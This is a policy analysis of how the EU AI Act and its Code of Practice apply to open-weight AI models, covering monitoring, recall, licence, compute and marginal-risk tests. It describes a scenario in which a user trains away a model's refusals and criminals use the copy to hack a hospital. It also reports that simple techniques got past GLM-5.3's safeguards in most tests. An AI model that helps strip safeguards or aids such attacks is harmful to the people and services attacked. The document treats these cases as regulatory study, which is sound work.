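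The provider of an open model may never find out about an incident, because it has logs only for its own service. The Code suggests several monitoring methods that do not depend on logs, such as following software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media. Providers must also review police and media reports and tell users and other companies where they can report incidents.

A first report must describe what happened and how the model was involved. Later reports must also analyse the cause, including what the user typed and how the model answered. An open-weight provider will rarely have this information. The Code requires the provider to report only to the best of its knowledge and to record what it does not yet know.

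An incident counts as unresolved until the provider has taken corrective measures and dealt with the related systemic risks, and until then the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. If the risk comes from copies that nobody can correct, it is unclear how the provider could close the case. It might have to argue that warning users and changing its next model are enough.

The duty to monitor a model may also end too soon. The Code requires monitoring until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A provider could take down its official download and argue that it no longer has to monitor the model, even though thousands of copies remain in use. The AI Office could reply that the model is still on the market if other companies continue to offer it. That reading fits the purpose of the duty better, because people can keep misusing a model after its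 developer withdraws it.

### Cybersecurity

The duty to protect weights from theft matters a great deal until publication. If someone steals an unfinished model and puts it online, its weights become public without the tests or safeguards that should have come first. Under the Code, providers must defend their weights against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Among other things, they must keep a register of every copy, encrypt the weights and limit the number of people who can access them.

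The European Commission accepts that measures to protect a model's weights lose their purpose once anyone can download them. Providers must protect a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The Act has no such end point, but under recital 115 providers must protect a model throughout its lifecycle only "if appropriate", which leaves room for one.

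Even so, an open-weight provider still has some security work to do. It may have unpublished versions of the model, such as the ones OpenAI trained to be as dangerous as possible and chose not to release. If such a version is more capable than any open model, the provider has to protect it. The provider should also prevent anyone from replacing the official files with a tampered version, although the Code's security measures mainly address theft.

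An open release can also relax other companies' duties. A provider does not have to follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Each new open model at the frontier therefore exempts more of the closed models behind it. The rule is hard to apply when a closed model is weaker overall but better in one dangerous field, because the Code does not specify how to compare the two. A careful provider would continue to protect such a model.

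### What a recall could achieve

The Commission's strongest power, under Article 93 of the AI Act, is to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models, and the EU AI Act's *Article 3* still has the original wording after the 2026 amendment. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" the return, removal from service or disabling of a system that deployers have already received. If the same meaning applies to models, a provider could comply with a recall by making a serious attempt, such as asking everyone to delete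 their copies, even if the attempt failed. The definition also leaves out people who use a system only for personal, non-professional purposes, because they are not deployers.

The provider can easily stop official distribution by deleting its own page on a repository, closing its API in the EU and ending updates. This would prevent many casual downloads, and companies that care about compliance would probably look for another model.

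Removing the copies that others have uploaded is harder. Popular open models soon appear in compressed and retrained versions under other people's accounts. Article 93 applies only to providers, and a repository is not one. A repository could still remove the copies voluntarily under its own terms of use. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, might offer a way to compel removal, since hosting services risk liability if they leave illegal content online after learning about it. It is unclear whether a withdrawn model counts as illegal content, and even if it does, the Act would not bind a website with no connection to the EU.

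Companies that sell access to the model on their own servers are in a similar position, and the provider's power over them depends on the licence. Moonshot could refuse to renew its agreements with the large hosts of Kimi K3. DeepSeek has already given everyone permission to run V4-Pro under the MIT licence. A licence that disqualifies a model from the exemption can therefore make a recall more effective.

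A model's size also affects how much hosts can limit its use after release. Few people can run a model as large as K3 on their own, so most of its use in the EU would stop if the main hosts dropped it. A determined criminal group could still rent enough chips elsewhere to run it. A model small enough for an office computer would remain in use whatever the hosts did.

A recall would therefore reduce ordinary use far more than deliberate misuse. It would be useful if a fault in the model harmed unsuspecting users, because they would have a reason to cooperate, but it would do little against people who had downloaded the model to attack someone.

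### An attack with a modified copy

Suppose a US laboratory that follows the Code publishes a systemic-risk model under the MIT licence. A user trains a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and uploads it to a repository under a new name. A criminal group downloads this version, runs it on rented servers and uses it to hack an Austrian hospital, which loses its computer systems for a week.

The hospital learns of the attack first. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, it must alert the national authorities within 24 hours. Neither has reason to suspect a particular model, because they see only the break-in. Two months later, the police seize one of the servers and find the weights. A specialist compares them with known models and identifies the original.

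| Who | Duty to report the model's role under the AI Act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | None, because it did not supply the model | Repair its systems and fix the weakness |
| The user who modified the model | None, because the change took too little computing power to make them a provider | Delete the upload |
| The repository | None, because it is not the provider | Remove the modified version and look for copies |
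| The laboratory | Report to the AI Office once it knows or has good reason to suspect that its model was involved | Warn others, update its risk assessment, change its plans for the next model |
| The AI Office | None; it receives the report | Question the laboratory, test the model, request restrictions |

Of these, only the laboratory has a duty to report the model's role, but it won't hear about the case unless the police, a journalist or a researcher tells it. It would then have five days to report if it treated the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the disruption counted as irreversible. Its report would have large gaps because the laboratory never saw the criminals' requests or the model's answers.

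Objecting that the criminals used somebody else's version would probably not help the laboratory. The European Commission makes a modifier responsible only for large modifications, partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how these change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of small ones, and the removal of refusals is among the most predictable. But the attack alone would not prove that the laboratory had broken the law. The AI Office would have to examine whether the laboratory had tested such a version before release and had good reasons to consider the risk acceptable.

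If the criminals had used the laboratory's API, the laboratory might have noticed the attack in progress. It could have closed the account, blocked similar requests within days and told the police which other organisations the group had targeted. This advantage is incomplete because criminals also buy access from illegal resellers, which makes them harder to identify.

With an open model, most of the useful responses have to come from organisations other than the provider. The repository can take down the modified version, which makes it harder for less skilled attackers to find. Other hospitals can fix the same weakness. The report to the AI Office still has some value, because several reports about the same model could show that its provider had misjudged the risk, and could lead other laboratories to test their models for the same ability.

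### A ban or an earlier decision

Some critics think duties like these make open release impossible in practice. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* makes the weaker claim that requirements to monitor or control a model burden open developers disproportionately and implicitly favour closed models. It also objects that the third draft of the Code relied on measures that do nothing about the risk after publication, such as protecting unreleased weights. The final version partly answers these criticisms, because its security measures end at publication and much of the monitoring does not require access to users' data.

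The more serious version of the argument concerns the decision to release. A provider may publish a model only if the risk is acceptable, and any safeguards it relies on must withstand further training, which no known safeguard does reliably. If a model would be unacceptably dangerous without its safeguards, the duties therefore amount to a ban on publishing its weights, although a competitor with the same model could offer it through a filtered API.

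The risk duties do not bar all systemic-risk models from release, because many may be acceptable even after someone has removed all their safeguards. OpenAI reached this conclusion about gpt-oss by comparing the model's most dangerous version with a fixed level of capability. A provider could use the same reasoning under the Code, although OpenAI's study did not test the EU's rules. The duties therefore limit how dangerous an open model may be, but each provider sets this limit itself, subject to review by the AI Office.

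How often the limit prevents a release will depend on progress in AI. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating one of its closed products as High capability in biology. In AISI's cyber tests, leading open models were only months behind closed ones. If open models stay that close, more of them will reach capability levels at which their developers would have to rely on safeguards that do not last. The rules could then nearly ban open releases of frontier models without any change in wording, unless better filtering or stronger defences made such models acceptable.

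For now, the duties in effect move the decisive judgement about an open model's risks to before publication, when the provider has to take nearly all the measures available to it anyway.

The Code applies this logic to the provider but not to the regulator. The AI Office usually knows from the compute notification that a large model is coming, but the provider does not need approval to release it and only has to submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider may submit the full report up to 15 working days later if it has sent the main reasons for its decision and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. If the Office disagrees with the report on a hosted model, it can have the service restricted, but thousands of people may have already downloaded an open model's weights by the time the Office first sees the full reasoning.

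A staged release would largely solve this problem. The provider could offer the model through an API for a few months, send the AI Office its report and publish the weights once outsiders had tested the model. The Code lists this as a possible safeguard but does not require it. Publishing the weights would probably also count as a change that requires the provider to update its assessment first. Developers would lose some of the attention that a surprise release brings, and researchers would have to wait for the weights, but both could still have an open model.

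## Whether relief should depend on licence, compute or added risk

The EU decides which open models get relief by their licence and by whether they carry systemic risk, which depends mostly on training compute. Some researchers favour a third test, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools.

The choice between these criteria depends on which duties would be relaxed. As recital 104 implies, openness is a better reason for lifting documentation duties than for easing risk duties. A model that adds no risk may still be badly documented, and companies that build on it may need the missing information.

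### The licence

Under a pure licence test, developers would get relief if they let everyone use, change and share a model, however capable the model is. The justification would be that they contribute technology others can build on.

The licence test protects the shared stock of open models by giving developers a reason to leave out revenue limits and bans on commercial use. An official can apply it by reading the licence and checking that the weights are online, which takes minutes if the developer chose MIT or Apache 2.0. The regulator could publish a list of approved licences so that only custom terms would need a lawyer's attention.

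But regulators can learn almost nothing about a model's danger from its licence. For example, ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. The model card of the smallest version, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, gives a custom non-commercial licence, while the website of its developer, EvolutionaryScale, gives the MIT licence. The model passes the exemption's licence test only under the MIT licence, but a person with bad intentions could do the same things with it under either.

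Strict terms do little to stop such a person. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers struggle to enforce even limits on who may have the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights spread online in March 2023.

Defenders of a licence test can reply that the law should deal with danger when someone misuses a model. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, want legislators to regulate improper uses and leave the development of open models unrestricted. Developers would be liable for illegal uses only if they had designed the model to encourage such uses. This approach works well against a company that sorts job applicants unlawfully, because authorities can find and penalise the company. Anonymous attackers abroad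 are much harder to find and penalise, and prosecution after a biological attack would come too late to protect the victims.

### Training compute

The compute test is based on the observation that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers below the threshold get relief, and those above it can probably afford to comply with the duties.

The main advantage of using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, as the Act's notification rule expects, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once the model has begun to acquire them. The regulator can later check the estimate against the chip hours used. Engineers can also agree on how many operations the training took even if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

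The test misses models that are more capable than their compute suggests. DeepSeek's R1 was one of these because its developer trained it efficiently. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, has a similar effect. Suppose a company has a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It has this "teacher" write a trillion tokens of text and trains a "student" with 8 billion parameters on them. At two operations per parameter for each token written and six for each token of training, this takes:

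- writing the text: 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP
- training the student: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The total is about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold, unless the regulator also counts the teacher's own training. The student will not match the teacher in everything but may come close in the field the text covers. A developer that used another company's model as the teacher may not know how much compute that model took.

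*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* also describes the opposite error, in which a rigid threshold can catch inefficient or harmless models. It recommends that regulators adjust the threshold's result after testing what a model can do. The Act already allows some adjustment in both directions, through designation and rebuttal, but only for general-purpose models.

### ESM3, a model outside the categories

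That limit matters most for specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the Act covers ESM3. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence or structure, or keywords for what the protein should do, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers designing a vaccine, for instance, can try out thousands of variants this way before making any in a laboratory.

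The same abilities might help someone design a weapon. The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They concluded that providers of such models should be required to assess and reduce these risks under Article 55, but currently are not.

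ESM3 may fall outside the Act's systemic-risk rules, because these cover only general-purpose models and the articles leave it arguable whether ESM3 is one. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But ESM3 generates proteins, not the language, images or video that the Commission's rough test requires. The Commission also gives models of physical systems as an example of models outside the definition. Yet the designation criteria in Annex XIII list biological sequences as a type of input and output.

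Qureshi and colleagues appear to have made a compute error that affects their conclusion. They say that training the smallest model took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the Commission's lower threshold. The original announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, gives a figure of over 10^24 FLOP for the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an API. By the usual formula, one pass through the 771 billion training tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest model, a fifteenth of the lower threshold.

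Only the smallest model can be downloaded. If the Commission dropped the language requirement but kept the compute threshold, its test would cover the closed 98-billion-parameter model but probably not the open one.

It is also uncertain how dangerous the open model is. Its developers removed data on viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and unsupported by measurements, and that their seven steps simplify practical obstacles such as getting materials and access to a laboratory. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological models add much to the real risk. ESM3 is thus better evidence that the law has a gap than that a dangerous model has escaped regulation because of it.

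The researchers propose four ways to close the gap:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model.
- It could revise the Guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by counting models that do many different tasks within one field.
- The legislators could amend the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose.
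- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls, which do not currently list biological models, or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with revised Guidelines, but a court might not accept it. Designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 cannot write text, so the Commission would have to show that the model's impact is comparable. An amendment would be slower but would not depend on a broad reading of the definition.

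### Marginal risk

The open version of ESM3 would pass a licence test because it uses the MIT licence, and it would pass a compute test at any threshold yet discussed. Of the three tests, only one based on added risk would require anyone to find out what the model can do.

Under an added-risk test, a developer would get relief if its release added little to existing risk. This is attractive because it links the duties to the harm they are supposed to prevent. If anyone can already download a model that is just as good at writing malware, expensive precautions for the next one will stop few attacks. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, traces this approach to a policy brief that urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technologies.

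Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with six steps. They applied it, among other things, to the use of models for finding flaws in software:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst describes the misuse, who might attempt it and with what resources. Here, the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers have long had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
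3. **Describe the existing defences.** Software makers can run the same tools first, add several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Closed models are easier to monitor, but their providers may struggle to tell an attacker from a defender.
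5. **Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Language models can also improve fuzzers and explain what a suspicious program does.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

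They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the same six steps led them to the opposite conclusion. People could train open image models to depict a particular person, run them on a phone or laptop and easily get around the safeguards, and there were already victims. The researchers thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading but worthwhile to act against versions made for this purpose and against the sites that distribute the images. Assessing each kind of misuse separately is more useful to a regulator than a single verdict on "open models".

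The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They judged that none of these six demonstrated an added risk on its own, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

Their finding on software flaws was soon outdated. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack on a software flaw without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not work on protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

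In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) disputes how much risk such a release adds. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, had argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become public in April. He expected more attacks, but saw this as an acceleration and not a new kind of danger. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely kept this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

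He also described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure victims to the site, so finding the browser flaw is only part of the attack. Step 1 of the framework is meant to bring out this kind of detail.

### Problems with using marginal risk in law

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. To turn it into a legal test, a legislator would have to add a limit on how much extra risk is acceptable.

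The regulator could list a few serious threats and name the best existing open model for each. The developer would remove its own model's safeguards, test both models on the same tasks and submit the results before release. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss included a similar comparison.

If relief depends on added risk, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer gets relief if its model's success rate on a dangerous task is no more than 5 percentage points above that of the best open model. Ten releases in a row could raise the rate from 10% to 60%, and all ten developers would get relief. A developer that ignored the limit would also help its competitors get relief, because equally dangerous models would then add no risk above the baseline.

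The regulator could instead compare every model with those available on a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then exceed the limit. But after a few years a fixed baseline would also become unrealistic, and developers would have duties for risks that exist whether or not they release their models.

It may be best to use a different baseline for each duty. Testing requirements could depend on a fixed baseline, so that the total increase in risk stays visible. Requirements to take costly precautions could depend on a moving one, since these precautions achieve little if an equally dangerous model is already available. The framework allows this because analysts can use it to compare a release with several alternatives, including hypothetical ones such as offering the same model only through an API.

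OpenAI's tests assumed an attacker with a million dollars, about nine times the cost of training a model with 10^23 FLOP at the rental price assumed earlier. A university that had to produce evidence by simulating such an attacker would spend far more on testing its model than on training it.

Many cases would depend on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that their models added no risk, most small developers would fail for lack of money. If the AI Office had to prove that they did, its 36-person evaluation unit could examine only a few releases a year. A workable test would need a first filter that takes little money or staff time, which the compute threshold already provides for large language models.

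### The gap between open and closed models

How much risk an open release adds also depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out private models, so the laboratories may have been further ahead.

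The gap between open-weight and closed models appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI had put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got different results when it tested GLM-5.2, which was released in June and preceded GLM-5.3. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber abilities matched those of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed closed models by less time in cyber abilities than it did overall.

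The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because open-weight developers tune their models more closely to the public tests. Legislators should be wary of writing any single figure into law.

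When open models are only months behind the best models, both companies and criminals get more capable models for free. This does not change which providers pass a licence test, but it makes a licence a worse basis for lifting risk duties. It barely affects the case for lifting documentation duties.

If developers keep the gap short by using more compute, more of their models will cross a compute threshold without any change in the law. If they use methods that need less compute, or distil closed models, capable models will stay below it. The regulator could then lower the threshold, but that would also catch a larger number of harmless models. The regulator would also have to act quickly, because a year's delay is several times longer than the general gap.

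An open model can be more useful for crime than an equally capable closed model, because a closed model with working safeguards may refuse to help an attacker. Fasano and colleagues found a difference of this kind between GLM-5.3 and Claude. Under a marginal-risk test, a short capability gap between open and closed models therefore favours open-model developers less than it seems to, since a release may add risk even when it adds little capability.

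Developers could also argue that their release would add only a few months of exposure, because somebody else would soon publish an equally capable model. Those months can matter in cybersecurity. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before similar models became widely available. The argument also becomes circular if every developer uses it, because each would justify its own release by predicting that the others would release theirs.

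### Four imagined models

The table shows the result of each test separately, based on three assumptions: any free and open-source licence passes the licence test, the compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the marginal-risk test compares a model with the best tools anyone can already download.

| Model | Licence test | Compute test | Marginal-risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, MIT licence | Relief | Relief (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP) | Probably relief, because many similar models exist |
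| Large language model: 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens, Apache 2.0 | Relief | No relief (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP) | Relief only if an equally capable model is already open |
| Protein designer that is unusually good at making toxins: 3 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, MIT licence | Relief | Relief (3.6 × 10^22 FLOP) | No relief |
| The same large language model under a licence that excludes large companies | No relief | No relief | Relief only if an equally capable model is already open |

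Under the present Act, the small language model qualifies for the exemption, but neither version of the large one does. The protein designer's developer probably has no duties under Chapter V, and so has fewer than the developer of the harmless small language model, who must still publish a training summary.

The two versions of the large model differ only in their licence, so a regulator concerned with danger should treat them alike, as it would under the compute and marginal-risk tests. Under those tests, however, the first developer would get no relief for letting everyone use the model. Under the licence test it would, but the maker of the toxin designer would get the same relief.

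### Combining the tests

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* proposes controls on specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. A model might lose relief, for example, if it could consistently exploit critical software flaws without human help. This kind of threshold would catch the protein designer if the regulator included biology. It would also avoid the rising baseline, because the limit would stay the same whatever other developers published. Somebody would still have to run the tests, and a model might pass only because the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

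The same paper suggests tiered access, in which most of a model's weights are public but only approved users get the sensitive parts, though it acknowledges that this is technically difficult. A simpler version already exists in biology. Biohub, which now maintains the ESM models, released new ones in 2026. Its paper *A world model of protein biology* describes how a safety team first examined comparable open tools and tested how much the new models would help with tasks relevant to misuse. Biohub then published weights under the MIT licence. Its online platform restricts requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, but researchers can apply for wider access.

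Biohub's review resembles a marginal-risk test, except that Biohub judged its own model and no law required the review. The restrictions on its platform do not apply to people who download the weights and run them elsewhere. Real tiered access would require Biohub to keep the more dangerous abilities out of the public weights.

Under staged release, a developer widens access to a model gradually. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, at least at first, and explore other ways to achieve the aims of open source. A legislator could build on this by granting relief only after a developer has offered its model through an API for a set period without serious problems.

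People would disagree about how long that period should be. A model that is three months behind the frontier when finished would be about nine months behind if its weights were released after a six-month wait. Many companies would have lost interest by then. A wait would also help less in biology, where defences take longer to develop.

A legislator could also grade relief by openness. Eiras and colleagues classify a model's components, such as weights, code and data, as fully closed, semi-open or fully open. They devised this scale to describe models, but it could also determine how much paperwork a developer is spared. A developer that published a full account of its data, for instance, would not have to repeat it in the technical file, while one that published only the weights would still have to write the data section. This would fit the legislators' transparency argument better than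 the present exemption does, because it would lift only duties that the published material has made unnecessary.

If the top grade required everything in the Open Source AI Definition, hardly anyone would reach it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information on data that the definition requires. Giving credit for each document separately would be better, because developers would gain something from every step. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* proposes stronger rewards, such as tax credits, grants or protection from liability, for developers who test carefully and publish details.

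The most convincing combination would require less paperwork for more open models and base risk duties on tested capabilities, using a compute threshold to determine which developers have to test. Specialised models would need a second trigger for testing, such as training on large amounts of biological sequence data, because a model like the open version of ESM3 would never reach a compute threshold meant for language models.

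## How the exemption may shape training and release decisions

In the EU, a developer has less paperwork if it releases a model under an open licence and trains it with less than 10^25 FLOP. The exemption could influence which licence a developer chooses, whether it publishes its weights, how it trains its models, which ones it keeps closed and whether it serves the EU at all. But developers have other reasons for these decisions, and most of those reasons probably matter more to them.

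### What the relief is worth

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 and raise the cost of developing a system or model by up to 17%. These figures cover the whole Act, whereas the exemption only spares developers from preparing two sets of documents and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative, so it must save them much less. A large company may save almost nothing on the representative if it can appoint its own EU subsidiary.

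At the rental price assumed earlier, training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, so even the full €400,000 would be only about 4% of that. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs about $112,000, so a small laboratory could spend more on paperwork than on renting chips. If the exemption changes any developers' plans, it will probably be those of small laboratories training models of this size.

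Companies that earn money from their models have more at stake in their revenue than in the savings from the exemption. If a company sells €10 million of access to a closed model each year, and publishing the weights reduces those sales by 4%, the loss would cancel out even €400,000 of savings. For Moonshot, €400,000 is less than half a percent of annual recurring revenue.

Market share can be a much better reason to publish weights than the exemption. A legal commentary published on Huxiu reports that the company Lindy cut its model costs by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4. It also reports that European companies saw the risk of depending on foreign suppliers after US export controls briefly took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. A developer that publishes its weights can win such customers, who then buy their own chips or rent them from a host.

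National policy and reputation also influence release decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed the Nvidia letter defending open weights only after news coverage had focused on their absence.

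### Standard licences or custom ones

A developer can lose the exemption over a single restrictive licence clause, which is a reason to choose a standard licence such as Apache 2.0. If developers respond to this incentive, custom licences should become rarer among models that could qualify. Releases from five developers offer mixed evidence of such a shift.

| Developer | Earlier releases | Later releases | Does the change fit? |
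|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025): own licence with a user limit | Muse Glimmer (August 2026): Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Tencent | Several Hunyuan models (2024 and 2025): own licence that excludes the EU | Hy3 (July 2026): Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Many models under Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8 (2026): restricted flagship, smaller model under Apache 2.0 | Partly |
| Mistral | Devstral 2 (2025): revenue limit, with a smaller version under Apache 2.0 | Medium 3.5 (2026): modified MIT; Small 4: Apache 2.0 | No clear change |
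| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025): attribution clause | Kimi K3 (July 2026): separate agreements for large hosts | No |

Google also wrote its own terms for Gemma 3, but it released that model in March 2025, before the Guidelines listed the restrictions that disqualify a licence. The terms are therefore not evidence of how Google responded to the list.

Moonshot's move towards a stricter licence is weak evidence against the exemption's influence on licensing, because K3 probably carries systemic risk and so would not have qualified for the exemption anyway. Alibaba and Mistral offer a better test, since both release smaller models under Apache 2.0 and restrict larger ones. If the exemption explains this pattern, the licences should change at around 10^25 FLOP. If the companies want to charge for their best models, the change should come wherever a model becomes valuable enough to sell.

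Meta's switch to Apache 2.0 also has a commercial explanation. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) presents the model as suited to private, low-cost use on people's own computers. A familiar licence helps a model like that spread because users don't need a lawyer to review the terms.

### Publishing weights for the sake of the relief

A developer that would otherwise keep its model closed might publish the weights to avoid the documentation. This is most plausible where the developer earns nothing from the model itself. Suppose a US start-up sells a note-taking app in the EU, built on its own model with 8 billion parameters. The European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market when its provider builds it into an app sold in the EU, so the start-up has duties whether or not it publishes the weights. If it releases the model under the MIT licence, it no longer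 needs a representative or the two sets of documents, and it gives up little if many similar models are already available.

A 2025 paper by Yew and colleagues discusses how companies could use the exemption for "avoision", conduct between avoiding a law and evading it that obeys the law's wording but defeats its purpose. The researchers looked for ways to escape the AI Act's scope, qualify for one of its exemptions or fall into a less regulated category. They included a strategy only if it was lawful on paper, contrary to the Act's aims and financially worthwhile.

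Researchers describe two ways of abusing the open-source exemption. One is open-washing, which can include publishing a model without the safety filters or watermarking tools that European companies would need to use it. The other is releasing a useful model to control the market. A company might do this to attract researchers who want to publish their work, get free labour from outsiders who build on its designs, or make AI so cheap that no rival can use it to threaten the company's main business. The researchers suggest the exemption may act as a kind of subsidy for such behaviour.

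But a company would get all these benefits without the exemption, so it would probably publish anyway. In that case, the exemption may be unfair to the company's competitors, but it does not change the decision to publish. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that they found little avoision of the Act because the law was so new. They relied partly on older cases from other fields, such as Japan's use of an exemption for scientific research to kill about 330 whales a year.

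Kazeeva is also critical, but expects the Act to reduce the supply of open models in Europe. She argues that its unclear provisions encourage "openish" AI and discourage people from contributing to open-source projects based in Europe. Her conclusion is based on legal analysis rather than a count of projects. It is plausible for small teams that cannot tell whether they qualify for the exemption, though teams that use Apache 2.0 have had less to worry about since the Guidelines appeared.

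### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

A developer might also limit its training compute to stay eligible. How much it would have to cut depends on which compute counts. The Guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but paragraphs 119 to 122 make important exceptions.

| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters, including in later training | Yes |
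| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Yes, including for samples the developer discards |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model is distilled | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
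| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of the count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. It has said that the list of exceptions may change as technology evolves.

The rule on parent models makes Kimi K3's classification less certain. If Moonshot combined K3's nine teacher models by distillation, it doesn't have to count the compute used to train them, only the compute used to generate any private data they produced. If it merged their weights, it has to count all of their training compute as well. If the teachers' training doesn't count, K3's classification depends mainly on whether its main training run used more than about 16 trillion tokens.

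### Staying below the threshold by distillation

Suppose a company has a closed model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. It wants to release an open model with 100 billion parameters that is almost as good. It uses the large model to generate 4 trillion tokens of text, keeps the better half and adds 10 trillion tokens from other sources. The small model trains on the resulting 12 trillion tokens.

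- Training the large model: 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP (not counted)
- Training the small model: 6 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP (counted)
- Writing the synthetic text: 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP (counted if the text stays private)

If the text stays private, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The company can reduce it to 9.6 × 10^24 by having the large model write only 3 trillion tokens and discarding fewer of them. If it published the synthetic text instead, the total would be 7.2 × 10^24, or 8.8 × 10^24 if the Commission still counted the discarded half, which is unclear from the Guidelines. Publishing would help researchers but also let competitors train on the output of the company's best model.

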